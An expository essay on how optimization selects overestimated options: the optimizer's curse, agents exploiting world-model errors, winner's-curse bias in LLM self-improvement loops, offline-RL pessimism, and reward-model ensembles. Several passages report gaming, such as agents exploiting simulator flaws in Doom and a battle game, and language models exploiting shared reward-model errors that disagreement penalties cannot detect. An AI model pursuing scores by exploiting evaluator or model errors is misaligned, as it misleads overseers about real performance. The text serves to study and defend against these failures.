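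As with bandits, every remaining example must have some chance of selection, so a learner that normally takes the highest score must sometimes pick at random. Choosing difficult examples can then make the estimate more precise. If the probability of picking an example is exactly proportional to its loss, a single label gives the correct average because the weight cancels the loss, though in practice nobody knows the losses in advance.

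The correction also improved training for linear regression. But for neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits, it made the results slightly worse, even though the weighted loss was a better estimate of the true loss. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new examples. Choosing unusually hard examples raises the training loss, which partly offsets the effect of overfitting. Correcting the selection bias removes this offset and leaves the full effect of overfitting.

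This may explain why active learning often works for neural networks even though most researchers ignore the bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found only two that mentioned the bias, neither of which corrected it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the corrective weights mainly for simple models and for evaluating a model after training, when overfitting to the evaluation data isn't a concern.

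### Calibration on the population and on the chosen examples

An actively trained model's calibration can be checked on the general population or on the examples the learner selects. In one of Snijders and colleagues' datasets, contradictions made up 15 percent of randomly chosen examples but 27 percent of those chosen for high entropy. A crude model trained on the selected examples, which always predicted the frequency in its training data, would give contradiction a 27 percent chance. That estimate would be calibrated on the selected examples but 12 points too high on the general population. Farquhar and colleagues' weights would tend to bring it back towards 15 percent, which would be too low on the selected examples.

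A model that learned the right probability for each input would be calibrated on both ordinary test examples and the examples the learner selects, but real models fall short of this to varying degrees. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (2023) tracks the expected calibration error (ECE) of actively trained models on four text datasets, but a low ECE on ordinary test examples wouldn't establish calibration on the next batch the learner selects. Prediction sets for actively chosen examples have the same problem.

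Calibration also affects which examples the learner selects. In Snijders and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty-based methods chose mostly easy examples at first and harder ones later. The researchers suggest that a model trained on only a few hundred labels has poorly calibrated confidence, so its scores don't reliably indicate which examples are difficult. As its confidence becomes more accurate, the learner gets better at finding hard examples, including the ones it can't learn.

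## How optimization selects actions whose value the model overestimates

An agent that pursues only reward can end up choosing uncertain actions by accident, whereas a curious agent seeks them out. An action can have the highest estimated value because it is good or because the estimate is too high. As a result, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated on average, even if no individual estimate is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

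### The optimizer's curse

Let μᵢ be the true value of option *i* and Vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it. The agent picks the option *c* with the highest estimate, while *b* is the option that is really best. Then V_c is at least V_b, because the agent picked *c*, and μ_c is at most μ_b, because *b* is the best. So, whatever the errors turn out to be,

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right side averages zero because the estimates don't affect which option is really best. The left side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever change the choice. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

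The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others. If the true values of two options differ by Δ and the errors are the same as before, the average overestimate is √2·φ(Δ/√2), where φ is the standard normal density. This overestimate is 0.56 when the options are equally good, 0.21 when Δ is 2 and only 0.01 when Δ is 4. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects some simulation results in their original paper but confirms this pattern.

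The same thing happens when an agent tunes a continuous decision to data. Suppose a planner picks the number that minimizes the average squared distance to *n* past demands with variance σ². The planner's estimate of the cost is then too low by 2σ²/n on average. Iyengar, Lam and Wang derive a general correction for this bias in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023). In a portfolio problem with 40 weights and 100 data points, the uncorrected average underestimated the cost, while five-fold cross-validation overestimated it because each portfolio was chosen using less data. Their correction tracked the true cost closely enough to identify the best setting.

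### When the curse favours unfamiliar actions

The derivation doesn't show which actions the errors make more likely to be chosen. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions whose true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. It knows 90 of them well and estimates their values with errors of standard deviation 0.1. The other 10 are unfamiliar, and the errors in their estimates have standard deviation 1.

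The raw estimates of familiar actions have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32, and those of unfamiliar actions √(0.3² + 1²), or 1.04. The highest of the 90 familiar estimates averages 0.78, while the highest of the 10 unfamiliar ones averages 1.61. An agent that picks the highest raw estimate therefore picks an unfamiliar action about 92 percent of the time, although unfamiliar actions are no better on average.

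A Bayesian agent would first shrink each estimate towards the average action. If τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the error, the expected true value given an estimate *V* is

V · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor is 0.90 for familiar actions and 0.08 for unfamiliar ones. A typical winning estimate of 1.70 for an unfamiliar action shrinks to 0.14, while a familiar action's 0.78 shrinks only to 0.70. An unfamiliar action would need a raw estimate of about 8.5, eight standard deviations above the mean, to match the familiar one.

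| Rule | Chance of an unfamiliar pick | Average estimate of the pick | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 92% | 1.63 | 0.19 |
| Highest raw estimate among familiar actions | 0 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Highest shrunk estimate | Less than one in a million | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The direction reverses because the spread of raw estimates, √(τ² + σ²), grows with estimation error, while the spread of shrunk estimates, τ²/√(τ² + σ²), falls. The maximum of a group depends mostly on its spread, so the raw rule tends to select the actions with the most estimation error and the shrunk rule those with the least. If we measure each action's error by the standard deviation of its raw estimate, a random action has an error of 0.19. The drift towards unpredictable actions is then 0.74 for the raw rule and −0.09 for the shrunk rule.

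The second row of the table shows that the curse doesn't always harm the choice. Among familiar actions, every estimate shrinks by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The agent expects 0.78 and gets 0.70, but no other use of the same estimates would have done better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes disappointment, which depends on the bias of the winner's estimate, from regret, which depends only on which option was selected. The curse reduces an agent's reward mainly when its estimates tend to have larger errors for some actions than for others.

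Shrinkage doesn't always favour familiar actions either. If the true values of the unfamiliar actions had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.3, their estimates would keep 69 percent of their size, and the Bayesian agent would nearly always pick one. It would be right to do so, because some of those actions really would be much better than any familiar one.

### Shrinkage depends on knowing which estimates are unreliable

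An agent that wrongly believes all its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks every estimate by the same 10 percent. The ranking of actions stays the same, so it still picks an unfamiliar action 92 percent of the time. If it recognizes that its errors on unfamiliar actions are larger, but believes their standard deviation is 0.3 when it is actually 1, it still picks an unfamiliar action about 61 percent of the time.

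Tests on typical actions may not reveal how serious this mistake is. Suppose the overconfident agent puts an interval of ±0.196 around each raw estimate, which would give 95 percent coverage if all errors had a standard deviation of 0.1. Coverage is 87 percent for an action drawn at random but about 7 percent for the action with the highest estimate, because that action is usually an unfamiliar one with a large positive error.

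Companies face this problem when they test many changes to a product and launch the ones that appear to work best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this selection exaggerates the measured effects of changes launched at Meta. The paper's method estimates a prior from the company's experiments and also gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the results less sensitive to a wrong prior. In simulations and tests at Meta, it reduced bias and improved interval coverage more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially violated. Meta can learn from past experiments, but an agent facing a new kind of action may have no data on how wrong its estimates of such actions tend to be.

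### Policies that exploit a world model

An agent that trains inside a world model searches through far more than 100 options. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the return the model predicts, so it can find a policy that scores well because the model is wrong about the states the policy visits. Researchers call this model exploitation. Unlike the independent errors above, a world model's errors are often systematic, and a policy can benefit from the same error at every step.

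David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early example in 2018, in which an agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. They trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained the agent entirely in the model's simulation of the game. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

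Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. The table gives the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the imagined monsters never shot, so the agent had nothing to learn from. It scored nearly perfectly in the imagined game but slightly below random play's 210 in the real one. With more randomness, the agent couldn't rely on a precise flaw in the model. Too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn.

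The problem persists in much more capable systems. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play a ten-hero battle game inside a world model. The model reproduced towers, lanes and total damage, but only 17 percent of real stuns, and heroes died 2.4 times as often in the real game as in the model. As training went on, the agent gradually stopped fighting. Its kills, deaths and wins in real games all fell, but no measurement inside the imagined game showed the decline.

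### The theorem on imperfect world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a better world model could rule out exploitation altogether. It defines exploitation by how two models rank policies. A world model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ whose true returns J and predicted returns Ĵ are in opposite order:

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

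In words, the model ranks the worse policy above the better one. A model that overestimates every return by 10 points isn't exploitable in this sense, because it still ranks all policies correctly.

The main theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning the set includes at least one policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same return.

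At each policy, the proof compares the direction of the small change to the action probabilities that raises the true return fastest with the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. If these directions differ, some step raises one return while lowering the other, and the policies before and after it form a misordered pair. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, the mathematical form of the returns implies that the two rankings agree everywhere.

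The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies whose true return is within a fixed distance of the best, although the true returns of any misordered pair in that set differ by at most that distance. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies. Some finite sets of policies are exceptions, but nobody has found a general condition that guarantees an exception.

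The theorem proves only that a misordered pair exists. The two policies might differ only trivially in value, or an optimizer might never encounter them. A model can also misrank many poor policies and still identify the best one. The paper separates large misorderings from negligible ones by calling a model ε-exploitable if both differences in the definition exceed ε. It then calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without risking ε-exploitability.

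### The safe horizon

For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the world model's largest error for any combination of situation and action, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next situation. If δ is 0.01, the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most one percentage point. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. If the effective horizon is at most *H*, the model can't be ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

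If δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, then H = ½ × (2 + √400) = 11. An agent with this horizon can earn a total discounted reward of at most 11, and when the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the true and predicted differences in their values cannot both exceed 1. With an effective horizon of 100 and the same δ, the guarantee allows misorderings of almost 50, out of a maximum total reward of 100. Extending the safe horizon about tenfold, from 11 to 101 steps, would require a model a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001.

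This follows from a bound on the error in the predicted return of any single policy. If one policy's true return is more than ε higher than another's, but the model predicts that it is more than ε lower, the model's errors on the two returns must add up to more than 2ε. At least one error must then exceed ε, which cannot happen below the safe horizon.

The formula depends on the largest error, which a test on typical inputs may miss. A model could be nearly perfect on 99 percent of inputs and completely wrong about one undocumented command. In that case δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps.

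For most models, though, the formula overestimates the largest misordering. In the paper's example world with three situations, a computer search found two exploitable models. With an effective horizon of 10, their largest misorderings were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula gave bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. No formula based only on δ can give a tighter bound, because this one is exact for some models. The results apply only to worlds with finitely many situations and actions, and they don't show how likely a given optimizer is to find a misordered pair.

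### How much exploitation occurs in practice

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested this directly with a planner that seems especially prone to exploiting its model's errors. The planner proposes five action sequences, then changes each in whatever direction most increases the predicted return. On a two-link pendulum swing-up task, they compared predicted and actual returns for three training runs, with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, which suggests the planner wasn't exploiting the model much. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to a short planning horizon and to replanning at every step.

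This is only one task, and the researchers caution that other models may be less accurate. They found larger errors with a simulated running dog that has 38 controls. One established planner overestimated the value of its situations early in training and underestimated it later. With another planner, episodes in which the agent's value estimates disagreed more had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. Such disagreement is the basis of uncertainty penalties, a common defence against exploitation.

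Other researchers try to repair the model instead. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) studies mazes in which an imperfect world model may let an agent pass through walls. A judge compares two imagined moves and chooses the more physically plausible one. If asked which move is better for the task, the judge might prefer the one that goes through the wall. The method concentrates these comparisons on places where several versions of the model disagree.

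In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. The same number of questions about randomly chosen places raised it to 93.2 percent. The judge was a program that knew the true rules, and the researchers didn't measure whether a planner performed better with the improved model. Their method reduced the errors that a planner could exploit, but the tests don't show how many of those errors a planner would have found.

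Preferences are also an inefficient substitute for real experience. When the researchers trained models from scratch, they needed about a million answers to match or improve on what the models learned from 1,000 observed moves.

### Why short horizons, replanning and fresh data help

A short horizon leaves errors less time to accumulate. If each imagined step has a 1 percent chance of departing from what would really happen, 5 percent of imagined episodes have gone wrong after 5 steps and 63 percent after 100. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a common compromise in which the agent imagines many short episodes, each starting from a situation it has really encountered. But an agent with a short horizon may miss the delayed benefits of an action unless it has a good estimate of what happens beyond the horizon.

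Replanning after every action, as in model-predictive control, limits the damage in a similar way, because errors about later steps don't build up in the real world. But replanning can't correct a mistake about the first step. If the model wrongly predicts that a harmful command is safe, the agent may run the command before replanning.

New data corrects the overestimates that optimization selects. In the example with 100 actions, suppose that trying an unfamiliar action once makes it familiar. An agent that follows the raw rule can then get a much worse result than it expected at most ten times before it runs out of unfamiliar actions. Its optimism leads it to test the estimates that are too high. Underestimated actions don't get the same correction, as with the learner that gave up on the better slot machine.

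A policy that keeps changing needs new data repeatedly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy visits. It describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that trains robot policies in a video world model and feeds the updated policy's real attempts back into the model. The battle-game researchers likewise retrained their world model on the policy's newest real games, which corrected the model in the situations the policy reached.

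They also kept each new policy close to the one that had done best in real games so far. A candidate could replace that policy only by winning on fresh random seeds, in games that hadn't been used to select the candidate. Without this rule, a policy might win its place through a few lucky games, and the optimizer's curse could return in the choice between policies.

### Selection noise in self-improvement loops

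Language-model systems that improve themselves face this problem. They propose changes to their own instructions, tools or code, score them on a small set of tasks and keep a change if the score rises. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version.

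Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true effects of the rewrites, and *e* that of the measurement error specific to each rewrite. If the system scores the rewrites on fresh tasks, the measured gain of the best of *K* rewrites is too high by an average of

(1 − h) · √(s² + e²) · κ

where h = s²/(s² + e²) and κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four. The factor *h* is the same shrinkage factor as before, and it gives the share of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite that is real.

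Suppose *s* is 3 percentage points and the error variance is 0.05 per task, within the range implied by Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 tasks, *e* is 5.6 points, and the best rewrite appears to beat the average one by 6.5 points, but only about 1.5 points of that lead are real. Increasing the number of tasks to 256 reduces *e* to 1.4 points, which shrinks the apparent lead to 3.4 points but raises the real part of it to 2.8.

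The formula describes the best rewrite before the system decides whether to keep it. Keeping only apparent improvements adds more bias when most rewrites are harmful. If a rewrite is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise, its measured effect is correct on average, but when it appears to be an improvement, the measurement is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations.

Most rewrites were harmful. The first often improved on a crude one-sentence instruction, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. Hu and Tang then ran a larger study whose design they had fixed in advance, and tested each final instruction on 600 tasks the loop had never used. When the loop reused the same 16 tasks in every round, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

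The problem was easier to see when the starting instruction was already good, because little real improvement was possible. In the planned runs with a newer model, the measured gains for loops with 16 tasks were 12.5 points on sorting questions by type and 14.1 on sorting bank customers' requests, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points. The same problem occurred with GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. With 16 validation tasks and a crude starting instruction, its validation score for the customer requests rose by 18.8 points, while accuracy on unused tasks rose by 1.2.

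None of the stricter rules tested for accepting changes reliably improved the final result. A Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the simple loop on average, and a rule that confirmed each winner on a separate half of the tasks ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the tasks may already make it harder for the simple loop to accept changes, because a current instruction that scored well by luck is hard to beat.

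Larger task sets helped in some cases. Using 256 tasks instead of 16 raised the real gain on sorting questions from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of two models, but there was no clear gain on grade-school mathematics. GEPA didn't benefit from larger sets, probably because smaller ones let it try many more instructions with the same resources.

These loops could also drift towards unfamiliar changes, because a measured gain is noisier when the rewrite changes more answers. With 16 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points for a small rewrite that changes 3 percent of the results, and about 11 points for a radical one that changes 20 percent. If the two kinds are equally good on average, picking the highest score favours the radical ones, just as the raw rule favours unfamiliar actions. Hu and Tang's formula doesn't capture this effect because it assumes equal noise for all the rewrites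 in a round.

It takes relatively few evaluations to audit how much of the reported progress is real. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. This audit removed the average bias. With it, the reported gain was typically off by 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 without it. But typical gains are only about that size themselves, so detecting a real improvement of a few points would take a few hundred unused tasks.

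## Penalizing uncertain actions, and how the penalty can fail

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner trains on a fixed dataset of past situations, actions and results. It can't act in the world until training is over, so it can't collect the new data that would correct its overestimates. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method's appeal for fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

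The learner therefore has no outcome feedback during training, and its policy can keep shifting towards an action that it overrates.

### The penalized reward

The usual remedy is pessimism, which reverses the sign of the uncertainty bonus in UCB. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give a widely used recipe:

1. Train several world models on the dataset.
2. For each situation *s* and action *a*, estimate the reward r(s, a) and an upper bound u(s, a) on the world model's error.
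3. Replace the reward with r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Train a policy inside the world model to earn as much penalized reward as possible.

If *u* is a valid bound, the true return of any policy is at least its penalized return. Let g(s, a) be the amount by which the world model overstates the value of what follows action *a*. Yu and colleagues show that

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Ê[r(s, a) − g(s, a)] ≥ Σₜ γᵗ Ê[r(s, a) − λu(s, a)]

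where γ is the discount factor and the average Ê runs over the situations and actions that the policy reaches inside the world model. The inequality holds if λu is at least as large as *g* everywhere. A policy can then gain nothing from model exploitation, because the penalty cancels every error that works in its favour.

In theory, the penalty has to be severe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *u* bounds the error in the model's probabilities, λ must be γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. A possible error of one percentage point would then reduce the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ by hand. Their *u* is the highest noise level that any of the world models predicts, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points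 out that this *u* estimates aleatoric uncertainty. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind now typically use disagreement between the models, which is closer to what the theory requires.

With the penalty, MOPO scored higher than the unpenalized algorithm it builds on in 11 of 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, though it beat all the other methods in only six. The agent could still learn behavior beyond what it had seen. Given data from a simulated cheetah that had learned to run, MOPO trained it to jump and reached an average return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to real robots.

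*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It labels a combination of situation and action as unknown unless it can guarantee that the world model is accurate there. When an imagined episode reaches an unknown combination, it enters a halt state with a large negative reward and stays there. The possible loss in reward depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown combination. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring the model's errors on known combinations, the upper bound on the loss is 90 percent of the largest possible loss if that happens after 10 steps, but less than 1 percent if it happens after 500. Yu and colleagues note that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar territory, which a halt state prevents.

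### Why only the best policy's path matters

A dataset may cover thousands of actions badly, but pessimism needs good data only on the best ones. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved this for a learner that subtracts a valid error bound from its value estimates at every step. The argument is short when there is only one step. Let μ(a) be the true value of an action, μ̂(a) its estimate and Γ(a) the penalty. The learner picks the action *â* with the highest penalized estimate, while *a*\* is really the best. Then

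μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a\*) − Γ(a\*) ≥ μ(a\*) − 2Γ(a\*)

The first and last inequalities hold because Γ bounds the error, and the middle one because the learner preferred *â*. The loss is therefore at most 2Γ(a\*), a bound that does not depend on the uncertainty of the other actions. Over many steps, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur along its path.

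Suppose a coding agent's logs contain 100 runs of an ordinary command that saves one minute, and one run each of 1,000 obscure commands that save nothing. The measured saving in each run has noise with a standard deviation of one minute. The highest of the 1,000 obscure estimates averages about 3.2 minutes, so a learner that picks the command with the highest raw estimate will almost always pick a useless one. A pessimistic learner instead subtracts a penalty of 4.06 standard errors from each estimate, which is wide enough that all 1,001 estimates fall within that distance of their true values with 95 percent probability. The penalty is 0.41 minutes for the ordinary command and 4.06 minutes for each obscure one, so the pessimistic learner picks the ordinary command more than 99 percent of the time.

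Jin and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in the worst case on problems with a linear structure. For these problems, their penalty is a multiple of the same w(x) that measures uncertainty in linear bandits. But if the dataset doesn't cover the best policy's path, the penalties along that path are large and the guarantee is weak.

### How the penalty selects its own errors

These guarantees require *u* to be valid for every action at once. An agent that maximizes r − λu favours actions with a high *r*, but it also favours actions with a low *u*, including those whose uncertainty it underestimates.

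Take 100 actions that are all worth 0, with independent, normally distributed estimation errors of standard deviation 1. The agent correctly reports *u* as 1 for 95 of them but wrongly reports it as 0.1 for the other five. With a penalty of 2u, the best of the 95 has an average raw estimate of about 2.5 and a penalized one of 0.5. The best of the five averages only 1.16, but it loses just 0.2 and ends at 0.96. The chance that the agent picks one of the five is

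∫ 5φ(y)Φ(y)⁴ · Φ(y + 1.8)⁹⁵ dy ≈ 0.72

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function.

| Penalty | Chance that the agent picks one of the five |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1u | 29% |
| 2u | 72% |
| 3u | 96% |

The agent prefers the five misjudged actions only because of the penalty, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference. The penalty can also reduce the agent's reward. If the five actions were really worth −1, the agent would pick one of them 0.3 percent of the time without a penalty and 25 percent of the time with a penalty of 2u.

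In the original example, the agent drifts towards actions whose uncertainty it *understates*. It doesn't drift towards unpredictable actions, because all 100 estimates are equally inaccurate, so a measure of prediction error alone doesn't detect the problem. Coverage reveals it, but only when measured on the actions the agent chooses. An interval of ±2u contains the true value for 91 percent of actions drawn at random but for less than 1 percent of chosen ones.

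Much of that failure comes from picking the best of many estimates, as with the bandit intervals. Even if every *u* were correct, coverage for the chosen action would be about 10 percent. A multiplier of about 3.3 would fix that, but if five actions had the wrong *u*, that multiplier would make the agent pick one of them almost every time.

### Ensemble disagreement far from the data

Whether pessimism works therefore depends on how often *u* is far too low in places the policy can reach. Some evidence from world models is encouraging. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between ensemble disagreement and actual error in imagined episodes of a simulated running cheetah. But this is one dataset, and a rank correlation shows only that larger disagreement tends to accompany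 larger error. Even with that correlation, *u* could be too small to bound the error, and the policy could find exceptions where disagreement is low but error is high.

Researchers have studied such exceptions more closely in reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. Unless people judge the new answers too, the reward model's errors go uncorrected, as in offline reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that single reward models gave mistakenly high rewards far from their training data. In one simple environment, averaging the rewards from five models removed the resulting failures.

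The results for language models were more mixed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks in five separate runs. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more once a language model had trained against one of them. Ensembles reduced the damage. In one test, reward models picked the best of many summaries, and another model compared the pick with an ordinary summary. It preferred the pick 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 percent for an ensemble with separate pretraining.

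All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. An assistant trained on an ensemble's scores wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The models all rewarded these features, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the r − λu penalty, subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean score, but the plain mean usually did as well or better. They suggest that training can push answers into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

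Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't detect such errors. Suppose each of *J* models makes an error c + eⱼ, where *c* is common to all of them and the eⱼ are independent. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(e)/J

expected disagreement = Var(e) · (J − 1)/J

The common error *c* doesn't appear in the second formula. With five models and Var(c) = Var(e) = 0.5, the expected disagreement is 0.4. Someone who assumed that all errors were independent would infer an error variance of 0.1 for the average, when it is 0.6. Adding models would reduce only the 0.1 that comes from independent errors. No statistic can recover *c* from the scores alone, because a good answer and a shared overestimate can produce the same scores, so some outside evidence of quality is necessary.

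Afrin and Shihab also tested a penalty on grade-school mathematics problems. Five reward models chose among 32 answers from a small language model that was rarely right. The chosen answer was correct for 10.8 percent of 120 problems with the penalty and 10.0 percent with the plain average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### The cost of caution

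Even a correct penalty can keep an agent from a better action. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot-machine arms and a dataset that contains only the first, which pays out half the time. Their ensemble's predictions varied about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first, so a large enough penalty made the agent choose the first arm forever. If every success rate for the second arm is equally likely, always playing the better arm pays 0.625 per round on average, while the penalized agent gets 0.5.

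The need to prove an improvement can also favour caution. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, study policies that assign treatments to people, using results from an earlier randomized policy. They estimate a new policy's effect by inverse-probability weighting, which is noisy if the policies differ a lot. The policy with the best chance of passing a significance test therefore stays close to the old one and makes a small, reliable improvement. Beyond that point, any gain in the expected outcome makes the evidence weaker. (Conformal policy control also limits how far a new policy may move from a tested one, but sets the limit by a tolerated level of risk.)

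A Bayesian alternative is to maximize the average return over all the world models that fit the data, without penalizing uncertainty. In the slot-machine example, Ni and colleagues trained an agent across many possible versions of the second arm. It learned to try that arm briefly and then keep whichever arm did better. This reduced its return slightly when the second arm was worse and increased it a lot when the second arm was better. The approach depends on feedback about outcomes while the agent is in use, so it offers no protection if the first try does irreversible harm.

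### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues extended this idea to simulated robots with an algorithm called NEUBAY. Without a penalty, they found, short imagined episodes caused severe overestimation. An agent that imagines *H* steps values its first action at

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ

where *Q* is its estimate of everything that follows. *Q* is especially prone to overestimation, because the agent trains its policy to choose actions with a high *Q*. With γ = 0.99, *Q* has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. A long episode replaces most of *Q* with rewards from the world model, which helps only if the model stays accurate that long.

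NEUBAY therefore ends an imagined episode when disagreement among its 100 world models exceeds the highest level in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, which treats the stopping point as a failure, NEUBAY continues the calculation with *Q*. In most tasks, a quarter of its imagined episodes lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement reduced the average score on 12 walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. The method still relies on *u* to decide how long to trust the models, so errors they share could mislead it too.

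The table compares average scores on a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. The last two rows compare only methods that use a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

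A pessimistic method has the highest average score in all four rows, though not always the same one. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from better policies with fairly varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with competent but narrow behaviour. These results fit the theory, since a narrow dataset from a competent policy covers good actions well but contains little information about the alternatives.

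Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a cleaner comparison because nothing else changes. On the 12 D4RL tasks, a mild penalty left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, while the strongest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. The right penalty raised a hopping robot's score from 54.2 to 105.8, but in the maze tasks where NEUBAY had any success, even the mildest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

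An offline learner wouldn't know which of these cases it was in. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the true environment, a common practice that is also used for the competing methods. The benchmark scores of both approaches therefore rely on some of the outcome feedback that offline learning is supposed to do without.

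## When calibration survives the agent's own selection

In several earlier examples, intervals that were accurate for randomly drawn actions were inaccurate for the actions the agent chose. Stated probabilities can fail in the same way, and a short identity gives the exact conditions under which they do.

### The selection identity

*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives the identity for systems that score many candidates and keep only some. Let *S* be a candidate's stated probability of success, and let *Y* be 1 if the candidate succeeds and 0 if it fails. The residual *R* = *Y* − *S* is positive if the outcome is better than the stated probability. Let *A* be 1 if the agent selects the candidate and 0 otherwise.

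Take only the candidates with one particular stated probability, and let *q* be the share of them that the agent selects. The product *RA* equals the residual for selected candidates and zero for the rest, so its average is *q* times the average residual of the selected ones. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

Cov(R, A) = q · E[R | selected] − q · E[R]

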